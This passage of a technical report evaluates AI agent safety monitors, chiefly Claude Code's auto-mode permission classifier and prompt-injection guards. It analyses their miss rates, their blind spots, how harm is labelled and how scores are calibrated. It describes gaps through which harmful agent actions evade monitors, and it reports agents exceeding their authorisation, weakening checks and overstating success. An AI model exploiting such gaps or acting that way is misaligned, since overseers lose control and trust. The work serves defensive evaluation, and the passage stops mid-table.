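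These monitors still rely on names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from AlignmentCheck on Llama, its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A site that gives its tools internal code names might see a similar drop. Names can also mislead. The models in the WebGuard study tended to rate a click on "Checkout" as high-risk, although the button often just opens the next page.

It is also unclear whether the question in the prompt explains AlignmentCheck's results, because AlignmentCheck differs from the trained detectors in other ways, including its far larger model and its lack of training on AgentDrift. PolicyGuard-4B provides some evidence, though limited, because it is a trained model that also compares actions with a text in its input. Its performance held up on unseen websites but fell sharply on ATBench. Comparing actions with a stated text may therefore help a monitor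 handle new subject matter, but not a new format or task. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice on AgentDrift, once with the user's request and once without it, and test both versions on AgentDojo.

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request also misses some harm. On the plans that Huang and colleagues collected, AlignmentCheck's accuracy was below 60%, about what a monitor would get by flagging nothing, though they point out that Meta did not design it for this task. The risks they cover include biased decisions and missing audit records, and an agent can produce either while doing exactly what the user asked. The request itself can also be harmful. If an employee tells an agent to send the customer list to a private address, the email matches the request, so the comparison gives no reason to flag it.

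## New users and organisations: Claude Code's permission classifier

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request depends on what the request contains. One employee lists the files the agent may delete, while another writes "clean this up" and assumes the agent can tell which files belong to colleagues. The best-documented deployed monitor of this kind is the classifier behind auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its published miss rates range from about 6% to 81%, and much of that variation seems to depend on how fully users state what the agent may do.

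### What the classifier reviews

Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask a user to approve actions one by one. Anthropic lets some routine actions, such as reading a file, run without review. The classifier reviews the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Users can also set their own permission rules, so the actions that reach the classifier differ between users.

The classifier has two stages, and the slower one reviews only the calls that the fast one flags. On Anthropic employees' traffic, the fast stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The slower stage also clears some dangerous actions, so on real cases in which the agent overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the fast stage to 17% after both.

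An organisation can edit three parts of the classifier's prompt. The first lists the domains, cloud storage, code repositories and internal services that the organisation trusts; by default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. The second lists what to block and has more than twenty default rules. The third lists exceptions. By August 2026, Anthropic had added rules that administrators can set and users' requests cannot override. It had also given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination.

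Two firms can therefore get different verdicts on the same upload, and both can be right. An error rate measured under one organisation's settings may also not hold under another's, even if their agents do the same things. Anthropic does not report which settings applied to its employees' traffic. A firm that has not listed its own servers would probably get more false alarms than one that has.

### Published error rates

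Two groups outside Anthropic have tested auto mode on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. An answer key lists which items the agent may touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Claude Code on the same requests.

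| Population | Sample | Result | Labeller | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' traffic | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% false positives | Not stated | By April 2026; classifier on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Real sessions in which the agent overstepped | 52 actions | 17% missed | An employee who refused the action, or a later review | By April 2026; classifier on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 actions | 5.7% missed | Harmful by design | By April 2026; classifier on Sonnet 4.6 |
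| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 harmful, 111 authorised | 81.0% missed, 19.8% false positives | Claude Opus, using the answer key | April 2026; agent on Sonnet 4.6 |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 91 harmful, 69 authorised | 70.3% missed, 31.9% false positives | Claude Opus, using the answer key | April 2026; agent on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | Not stated | 12% missed, then 7% | Harmful by design | By August 2026; before and after changes to the classifier |
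| Commands swapped into paid testers' sessions | 1,053 commands | 11% missed | Harmful by design | By August 2026; version not stated |
| AmPermBench requests, rerun by Yang and colleagues | 24 harmful, 52 authorised | 54% missed, 37% false positives | A program, using the answer key | November 2026; Claude Code 2.1.311, classifier on Sonnet 5 |

Of these, the 52 real cases are closest to the harm that auto mode is mainly meant to prevent, but the sample is small because Anthropic had to wait for an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. The 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52 cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and a different set of employees or projects could move the rate further.

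### Differences in the kind of action

The 5.7% and the 17% come from the same version of the classifier, and 5.7% lies outside the interval for the 52 cases, so the gap probably comes from the different mix of cases. Sending a password to an unknown server is wrong in almost any session, so the classifier can block it with little information about the user. But whether a deletion oversteps depends on what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

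The false positive rate also depends on the kind of work. Yang and colleagues ran version 2.1.311 on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo as well, where it wrongly blocked about 12% of authorised actions, compared with 37% on the AmPermBench requests. In the April test, the classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised actions when the request concerned development systems or other low-impact targets, and 34.8% when it concerned production systems or other high-impact ones. With the same classifier and settings, a team that mainly maintains live services could see several times as many wrong blocks as a team that writes prototypes.

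Some of the difference may come from how Ji and colleagues counted false positives. After a block, the agent often retried the same work one item at a time, and they counted each further block of an authorised item as another false positive.

### Actions the classifier never reviews

Of the 142 harmful actions in AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 27. The classifier reviewed and allowed 64, and the other 51 belonged to kinds of action that Claude Code allows without review. If a share u of harmful actions never reaches the classifier, and the classifier misses a share m of those that do, then

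overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m.

Here u is 36% and m is 70.3%, which gives an overall miss rate of 81.0%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of what it reviewed, the overall rate would still have been 47%.

The unreviewed share, u, depends on the kind of task, and was 58% of the harmful actions in one of the four kinds and zero in another. A company that wants to know how much harm auto mode would miss has to estimate u from its own agents' logs, because testing the classifier alone can't measure it. AmPermBench is also a poor guide to u elsewhere, since its agents worked in small simulated environments that lacked some of the usual tools.

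Excluding the unreviewed actions lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, still far above Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the workload and see no contradiction between the two results. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent overstepped during ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side, such as two jobs with nearly the same name but different owners.

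This reading seems right, but it should do little to reassure a team whose requests resemble the benchmark's. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking three in ten at random. In the November rerun it blocked 46% of the harmful actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained detectors that Abbasi and colleagues moved to AgentDojo also fell to chance, but there the tools and log format were new. Auto mode was working with ordinary developers' tools, and the requests caused the difficulty.

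### Differences between versions

The April and November results don't establish that the classifier improved, although the share of harmful actions it missed fell from 70.3% to 54%. The requests were the same, but the classifier's version, the agent's model and the labelling method had all changed. The newer agent also proposed different actions, and the classifier reviewed 24 harmful ones in November, compared with 91 in April. With only 24 cases, the interval around 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, which includes the April figure.

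The classifier's verdict on the same action can also vary. Yang and colleagues obtained three sets of verdicts on those 24 actions, with 13, 10 and 16 misses.

Apollo Research's test, with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, is the only one in the table that compares two versions of the classifier on the same attacks. Anthropic's main change was to give the newer version more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped against attacks of this type. The test doesn't measure how many ordinary cases of overstepping the new version misses, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

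A new version can also miss fewer harmful actions without having better judgement. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the 24 harmful actions fell from 10 to 1. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the slower stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on 224 authorised AgentDojo actions rose from 23 to 134.

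Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on two more benchmarks in *Shall We Approve?*, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model. Their results are therefore for a different monitor and can't be compared with Anthropic's.

### What the user has authorised

Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues checked this for the 143 harmful actions that three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code) proposed in their runs. For 132 actions, the rule that made the action harmful appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. A typical request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only files belonging to the user, but the request had not mentioned that limit.

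They then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. They reran each product's classifier on the same recorded actions.

| Classifier | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
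| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The tools, agent, actions and classifier were the same in both conditions, and one sentence from the user removed most of the errors. The Codex range comes from two runs, and its fall in wrong blocks could be due to chance. Few of the changes in setting described so far affected a monitor this much. Misses and false alarms both fell, whereas changing the threshold would have reduced one and increased the other.

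The figures with stated limits are close to a best case. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken ones. Real users would have to know the limits and take the trouble to write them down. Claude Code's 8% miss rate is based on 2 misses in 24, with an interval from about 2% to 26%.

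Tool results gave the monitors more information about the items, but this helped only when the limits were also stated. In a separate comparison, nine models judged the 143 harmful actions and 84 authorised ones under a common procedure. With the original requests, they missed 58% of the harmful actions, and 62% when they also received the tool results. With the limits stated, they missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them. A monitor can use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague only if it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. Once it knows this, the tool results can matter a great deal, because they may be the only place that names a job's owner.

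Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples of an action to block, an agent is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. By this standard, the classifier should have blocked many of the AmPermBench actions counted as missed, even though it had no access to the rules they broke. But it should also have blocked many actions that the answer key allows, where the agent guessed correctly, and the benchmark would count those blocks as errors.

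The wording of a request also affects how often the agent proposes harmful actions. Claude Code's agent proposed no harmful action in the 32 requests that named the item to change. It did so in 6% of the requests that named a single ticket and 38% of those that gave a range of tickets. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a harmful action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. For users who write precise requests, the classifier therefore works better and the agent proposes harmful actions less often. A team's average miss rate could hide a large difference between its careful and hurried members.

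A clear instruction from the user can also change a verdict from block to allow. In the tests for *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message asked for. A permission system should mostly work this way, but it means the monitor gives little protection when the user makes a mistake.

Other monitors also have trouble following permissions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) has 40 test scenarios, each with four versions that involve the same operation but different permissions. Depending on the method of review, monitors judged all four versions correctly in anywhere from none to 34 of the scenarios. Because the scenarios were written for the test, these counts don't measure how often monitors fail in practice. But they show that a monitor can reliably recognise a type of operation and still be wrong about who may perform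 it.

### Comparing auto mode with its users

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 professional testers it hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

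The result is strong evidence that fatigue doesn't affect the classifier as it does people. The recall estimate applies to obvious cases, because the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. They would perhaps not be much more careful, since Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts.

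Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't measure the classifier's error rate. Users also chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different habits or less risky work. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which may exclude many companies.

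A test by the company Trajectory Labs provides even less evidence about the classifier. None of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all attacks even without auto mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%.

The users of auto mode have changed since most of these measurements were made. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview to Team plan customers, who had to switch it on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283. The classifier now reviews the work of many people who never chose auto mode, so error rates measured on Anthropic's engineers or early volunteers may not apply to them.

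### Differences between organisations and languages

Anthropic gives one figure for a named customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but mistaken blocks alone could produce the same figure. If each session contained 26 reviewed actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, about 10% of entirely harmless sessions would include a block. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions at Gusto to estimate how many were blocked by mistake.

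*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, comes closer to a comparison between sites. It applied the same two monitors to sessions by Transluce's own staff and to public sessions from *SWE-chat*, a growing collection of about 6,000 coding sessions by open-source developers. Both monitors are prompts for Claude Opus 5 with long criteria. One looks for agents that weaken a review or a test without the user's permission, and the other for agents that overstate what they have achieved.

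| Behaviour | Flagged in public sessions | Flagged in Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a check, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Weakening a check, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overstating success, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The monitor for weakened checks flagged public sessions about twenty times as often as Transluce's own. Higher prevalence, higher recall or more false alarms could each explain the difference, so it doesn't show whether the monitor was more or less accurate on public sessions. Because the monitor flagged only 0.7% of Transluce's own sessions, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.7% of the harmless ones. For the public sessions, the same reasoning allows a false-positive rate of 15% or more. Transluce refined the criteria by reading flagged sessions, with particular attention to false alarms in severe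 cases, but it does not report error rates for each source.

Prevalence probably differed between the two sources. An agent can weaken a review only if the session includes one, and many coding sessions don't. A single user of the public collection accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user had written detailed rules about code review, which gave the agent more rules it could break. Rules meant to make an agent safer can therefore raise the number of violations a monitor finds. The two sources may also differ in their agents and tasks. Transluce considers even comparisons between models unreliable, because people use different models for different work.

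Comparing accuracy fairly between organisations would require people to label a random sample of sessions from each, including unflagged ones. None of the auto mode tests above does this for more than one organisation. Anthropic, Ji and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues also do not report error rates by the user's language or programming experience.

The user's language could well affect the classifier's errors, because the classifier infers permission from the user's own words. A polite request in one language can resemble a vague suggestion in another, and Anthropic tells the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Researchers could test this with the design that Yang and colleagues used. They would keep the recorded actions fixed, have fluent speakers rewrite the requests in other languages, and compare the verdicts. This would show whether language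 alone changes the classifier's errors, but not whether speakers of those languages ask for different things.

The effect of a user's experience is harder to isolate. A senior engineer may name the exact branch to delete, while a beginner may ask for a general tidy-up. The AmPermBench results suggest that the beginner would then see more harm and more errors. But the senior engineer may work on production systems, where the classifier wrongly blocks more actions, or may leave out limits that everyone on the team already knows. To separate these effects, a company would need to compare users of different experience on the same kind of task.

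## How harm is labelled and which misses stay unseen

Two companies can run the same monitor on the same sessions and report different error rates, because an error rate compares the monitor's flags with labels, and the companies may label harm differently. Hospitals have had this problem with a model that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed worse on new data, and *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) attributes at least part of the drop to a more careful definition of sepsis in that data.

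### What counts as harm

When an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, a company that only wants to prevent losses can treat the session as harmless, but a security team that tracks attackers wants to know about it. When Abbasi and colleagues counted such failed attacks as harmless instead of excluding them from their AgentDojo test, the AUROC of the transferred regression with tool counts rose from 0.473 to 0.626, although the detector hadn't changed. AlignmentCheck on Llama fell only slightly, from 0.930 to 0.916, because it separates successful attacks from failed ones almost as well as from ordinary sessions.

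The definition of harm matters even more for the simple rule that searches for AgentDojo's five fixed attack phrases. If a session counts as harmful only when the agent obeyed the attacker, the rule catches nearly all harmful sessions but also flags about 88% of harmless ones, most of which are failed attacks. If any attacked session counts as harmful, the rule catches about 96% of them and raises no false alarms.

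Some of AgentDojo's attacks try to stop the agent from finishing its task, and AgentDojo counts them as successful whenever the task is left unfinished. An agent that fails for an ordinary reason during such an attack therefore counts as hijacked. This affects 101 of the 2,294 compromised traces.

Other collections draw the line elsewhere.

| Collection | What the label describes | What counts as unsafe |
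|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | A whole session | Risky conduct by the agent, such as obeying an instruction found in a tweet |
| ATBench | A whole session | An unsafe action by the agent; meeting an attack and handling it is safe |
| WebGuard | One action on a website | An action with risky consequences, such as posting a public review |
| PolicyGuardBench | A whole session and one written rule | Breaking the rule |

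If a user asks an agent to email a colleague and it does so, the session is safe by ATBench's definition, but WebGuard's annotators class sending an email as high-risk. In PolicyGuardBench, the label depends on the rule. Wen and colleagues give the example of buying alcohol, which a shopping site may allow and a workplace purchasing system may forbid. They object to treating every broken rule as a danger, and found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often rated clear rule violations as safe. That isn't necessarily a fault in Llama Guard, because its developers trained it for a different task.

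In ATBench, Li and colleagues broaden the definition in another way, by counting wasteful execution and inaccurate information among the ways an agent can be unsafe. Zheng and colleagues read all 307 false alarms that their guard model, StepGuard, raised on five test sets. They concluded that 64 of them flagged poor work, such as inefficient planning, rather than a safety problem. A company that counts wasted money as harm might want some of those flags.

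Borderline cases can reverse a comparison between monitors. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced TS-Bench, which labels single tool calls as safe, unsafe or borderline. Part of it comes from AgentHarm, a collection of malicious requests. In that part, a call to a plainly harmful tool is unsafe, and any other call that serves the same request, such as a web search, is borderline. Of its 731 calls, 315 are borderline. The three guards below answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so their answers were the same under both ways of scoring.

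| Guard | Borderline calls flagged | Accuracy if borderline is unsafe | Accuracy if borderline is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79% | 81.5% | 56.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 94% | 71.1% | 33.2% |
| Safiron | 29% | 46.1% | 64.0% |

Safiron is the worst of the three by 25 points in one column and the best by 7 in the other. The first column follows from the recall figures Mou and colleagues report. A company that wants to stop a malicious request at the first search should use the middle column, and one that wants to stop only the harmful act should use the last.

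### How often people agree

Even with a shared definition, people label some sessions differently. For PolicyGuardBench, a language model produced most of the labels by following human examples, and people checked the low-confidence cases. When people relabelled 287 session-rule pairs, they agreed with the existing label on 89.8%. PolicyGuard-4B, the monitor trained on this data, also matches about 90% of the labels. If another monitor reached 95%, it would be hard to tell whether it applied the rules more accurately or reproduced more of the labelling model's tendencies.

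ATBench's labels look more reliable than this, but the evidence is weaker. Two reviewers checked each of its 1,000 sessions, a third settled disagreements, and they changed 5 verdicts. But the reviewers were on the team that built the collection, and they were correcting existing labels, which people may be inclined to accept. In a separate study, three people independently labelled 50 sessions already known to be unsafe. They matched the final labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from and 67% on how the agent had failed. Neither study measured how often independent people would agree on whether a session is unsafe.

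The most thorough measurement comes from offensive security, where companies hire people to break into their systems within agreed limits. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 30 tasks in which the easiest route to the goal crosses a limit set by the user. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 sessions. They judged whether each call broke the limits, given the user's request and everything that had happened so far. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls did.

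The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of calls. This is less impressive than it sounds, since most calls were plainly harmless and people who rarely object will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases that two people label the same way, and pₑ is the share expected if each labelled at random but kept to their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average over pairs of testers was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. With so few violations, that average corresponds to two testers agreeing on about 95% of calls. PolicyGuardBench's 89.8% corresponds to a higher kappa, roughly 0.79, because violations make up 42% of its cases and chance agreement is much lower.

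The testers disagreed on about 580 calls, more than the roughly 380 that a majority labelled as violations. If a company counted a call as a violation whenever at least one tester objected, prevalence would rise from 7.7% to at least 11.9%. Some of a monitor's false alarms would become correct flags, and some calls it had been right not to flag could count as misses.

Caldwell and colleagues compared each tester's labels with the majority label of the other four and got an average F1 of 0.78. GLM-5.2, the best of the eight language models they tried as monitors, reached 0.66. A good monitor could exceed 0.78, which they treat as the most to expect from one, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. Reviewers at different companies might agree less than these five, who shared a profession and the same written ground rules.

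A monitor's input must also indicate which definition applies. Seven of the eight models caught less than 5% of violations when they received only a general policy and the proposed call. With the user's request added, they caught between 60% and 94%. Further context didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 81% to 43% when it also received the agent's earlier calls.

### When people review only flagged sessions

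Reviewing sessions is expensive, so a company may have people read only the ones its monitor flagged. Attacks the monitor missed then never get labelled. Medical researchers call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors order a definitive examination for patients who test positive but not for most of the others.

Suppose a company runs a monitor on 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are harmful.

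| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |

The monitor flags 120 of the 200 harmful sessions, so its recall is 60%. But if reviewers read only the 500 flagged sessions, they find only those 120 harmful ones, and recall appears to be 100%. User complaints might reveal 10 of the 80 misses, but apparent recall would still be 92%.

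Suppose the reviewers also read 950 unflagged sessions picked at random and find 8 harmful ones. Adding these to the 120 harmful sessions that were flagged gives a recall of 120 out of 128, or 94%. This is still far too high, because the reviewers read every flagged session but only a tenth of the others. Combining the counts this way also gives a false-positive rate of 29%, when the real rate is about 4%.

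Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group of reviewed sessions back up to its full size. If the monitor flagged n₁ sessions and left n₀ unflagged, and p₁ and p₀ are the harmful shares among the reviewed sessions of each group, then

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀).

Here p₁ is 120/500 and p₀ is 8/950, so the estimated number of misses is 9,500 × 8/950 = 80, and the estimated recall is 60%. Replacing each p with 1 − p in the recall formula gives the false-positive rate.

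The correction assumes that, among sessions with the same verdict, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be reviewed. Random selection guarantees this. If reviewers instead pick unflagged sessions that look suspicious, and find 40 harmful ones in 950, the formula gives 400 misses and a recall of 23%. A company can still review some kinds of session more heavily if it samples at random within each kind and scales up the results for each kind separately.

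Random sampling removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 8 harmful sessions in a sample of 950, a 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 41 to 157, so recall could be anywhere from 43% to 75%.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample, because nearly everything in it is harmless. If reviewers label 1% of its harmless sessions as harmful, they add about 9 false cases to the 8 real ones, and the estimated recall drops from 60% to about 41%. Given how often the penetration testers disagreed, a 1% error rate seems optimistic. It would be sensible to have a second person check every supposed miss, since there are few of them and each stands for ten sessions.

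The 52 real cases that Anthropic used to test Claude Code's classifier avoid the worst of this bias because they came from employees' refusals and a later review, not from the classifier's own flags. But a harmful action that nobody noticed can't be among the 52. If the classifier is more likely to miss such actions, the published miss rate of 17% is too low.

### How blocking changes the record

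A monitor that blocks actions changes the sessions that people later review, just as doctors who act on a risk model's forecasts can make those forecasts look wrong.

A well-known pneumonia model shows how misleading such data can be. In its training data, patients with asthma were more likely to survive than other patients. Lasko and colleagues attribute this to hospitals being more likely to admit them straight to intensive care. The model was right about survival under usual care, but the researchers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and survival under usual care was a poor guide to that for patients with asthma.

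A company could make the same mistake by retraining its monitor on sessions that an earlier version had guarded. If it labels sessions by whether money was lost, every attack that the old monitor blocked is labelled harmless, and the new monitor learns to treat planted payment instructions as safe. Labelling the proposed action instead of the outcome avoids this, but reviewers then have to judge what the action would have done.

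Blocking also means that recall on recorded calls doesn't determine the share of attacks stopped. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and its errors are independent. If an attack needs one such call and the agent gets one try, 10% of attacks succeed. If the agent can try up to three different versions of the call, 27% succeed. If the attack needs two harmful calls and the agent gives up after the first block, 1% succeed. A recorded trace can't show which of these would happen, because it contains what the agent did when nothing stopped it.

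### From recorded calls to a running agent

Zheng and colleagues tested several guards on recorded AgentDojo calls from TS-Bench. They also placed each guard in front of a running agent, a Qwen3.6 model, and blocked every call that the guard judged unsafe. If an attack depends on a single harmful call and the agent doesn't get past a block, the attack's expected success rate is the unguarded rate of 25.1% multiplied by the share of harmful calls that the guard misses. We calculated the recall and expected success rates in the table from the published accuracy and F1.

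| Guard | Accuracy, recorded calls | Recall, recorded calls | Expected attack success | Actual attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 25.1% | 89.7% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 99% | under 1% | 1.2% | 90.7% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 73% | 7% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 86.6% | 62% | 10% | 12.3% | 93.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 65.2% | 95% | 1% | 18.1% | 85.3% |

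The test on recorded calls predicted well how three of the four guards would perform in a running agent, but it was badly wrong about ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent flagged nearly all the harmful recorded calls and about 47% of the harmless ones, so it should have stopped almost every attack and ruined many tasks. In the running agent, it missed more attacks and ruined fewer tasks than predicted.

ShieldAgent did much better when Mou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with two other agents. About 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% and 18% without a guard. This may be because they passed the guard's analysis back to the agent, while Zheng and colleagues told the agent to reconsider without giving the guard's reasons. In a test on ASB, another collection of prompt injections, giving the agent an explanation made a large difference. Without a guard, 86.5% of attacks succeeded. With TS-Guard,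 26% succeeded when the agent received only the safety rating and 7% when it received the full explanation. However, the agents and other details also differed between the two ShieldAgent tests, which could account for the better result.

The response to a flag also affects how many of the users' tasks the agent completes. With GPT-4o as the agent and TS-Guard as the monitor, about 1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded whether a flag ended the session or returned feedback to the agent. But the agent completed 21% of the users' tasks when flags ended the session and 43% when it received feedback. A test on recorded calls would give the same result for both.

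The labels in the two tests don't match exactly either. In TS-Bench, an AgentDojo call that serves the attacker counts as unsafe only if it changes something. Mou and colleagues removed calls that only read data for the attacker because their effect was ambiguous, but a guard in a running agent has to judge those calls too.

The recorded AgentDojo test predicts results in other environments much less well. Zheng and colleagues also ran the guards on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and tool results that sometimes contain helpful instructions. The guards ranked in the same order as on AgentDojo, but StepGuard cut the attack success rate by only 56%, from 21.2% to 9.3%, compared with 95% on AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent blocked as heavily as its recorded results suggested, reducing the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3 and the share of harmless tasks completed from 71% to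 19%.

Small differences on recorded data can become larger in a running agent. An adjustment to StepGuard's training raised its accuracy on harmless recorded cases from 75.3% to 78.4%. The same adjustment raised the share of tasks that the running agent completed by about 5 percentage points on AgentDojo and 7 on AgentDyn. StepGuard checks about four calls per AgentDojo task, and one wrong block can make the whole task fail.

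## Scores, thresholds and recalibration

If a monitor raises too many false alarms at a new site but still scores harmful sessions above harmless ones, the company may be able to fix the problem by moving the threshold or rescaling the scores, which takes far less labelled data than retraining. Most monitors will probably need some adjustment like this, because in several experiments a threshold failed on new data even though the ranking stayed accurate. But rescaling can't correct a bad ranking, and it sometimes hides a fault that needs fixing.

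### Measuring calibration

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 sessions and the average score is 0.10. If the scores are accurate estimates of risk, about 100 sessions should be harmful. The ratio of observed to expected harmful sessions (O/E) is ideally 1. If reviewers find only 20 harmful sessions, O/E is 20/100, or 0.2, and the monitor overstates the risk fivefold on average.

O/E compares only the totals. To examine the scores across their range, testers convert them to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit the line

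logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(p)

to labelled sessions. The fitted b is the calibration slope, which is below 1 when the stated risks are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to the average. For the calibration intercept, the tester fixes b at 1 and fits only a. An intercept of 0 is ideal, and a negative one means that the monitor overstates risk on average.

A model can have a good ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) but a poor calibration slope. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its O/E was almost perfect at 1.01, but its slope was 0.72. Predicted risks up to 15% were about right, while those above 20% were too high. Too few patients were at high risk for these overestimates to noticeably change the O/E. Riley and colleagues therefore ask testers to plot observed against predicted risk as a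 smooth curve over the whole range. They also warn testers to expect some miscalibration in any external validation, and more when the new data differ more from the old.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

The most predictable cause of a bad O/E is that harm is rarer at the new site than in the development data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a session is harmful equal the odds before anyone has looked at it, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that score occurs among harmful sessions than among harmless ones. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π′, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and the corrected risk p′ follows from

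logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π).

If a monitor trained on data that were half harmful gives a session a score of 0.50 at a site where 2% of sessions are harmful, the score must be corrected for the lower prevalence. The log-odds of the score and of the old prevalence are both 0, and the log-odds of the new prevalence are ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. The corrected log-odds are therefore 0 − 0 + (−3.89) = −3.89, which is a risk of 2%. This equals the site's prevalence because a score of 0.50 on balanced data means that the monitor found nothing to distinguish the session from the average one.

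A score of 0.90 becomes 16%, and a score of 0.98 becomes 50%. To flag only sessions that are more likely harmful than not, a company would have to raise its threshold on the original scale from 0.50 to 0.98.

The old prevalence in the formula, π, has to be the effective prevalence in training, which may differ from the share of attacked sessions in the data. In AgentDrift, for example, 44% of sessions are attacked, but Abbasi and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight when they fitted their regressions, so π should be 50%.

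The correction also assumes that harmful sessions look the same in both settings, and that harmless sessions do too. This is roughly plausible for a monitor that detects hijacking, but not for one that forecasts whether a deletion will destroy work. Even for hijacking, the attack rate will rarely be the only difference. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of dataset shift occur together more often than not.

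### Updates that need labelled sessions

If the correction isn't enough, a company can estimate the adjustment from its own labelled sessions. The table lists the options in order of how much data they need.

| Update | What the company estimates | Data needed | Can it change the AUROC? |
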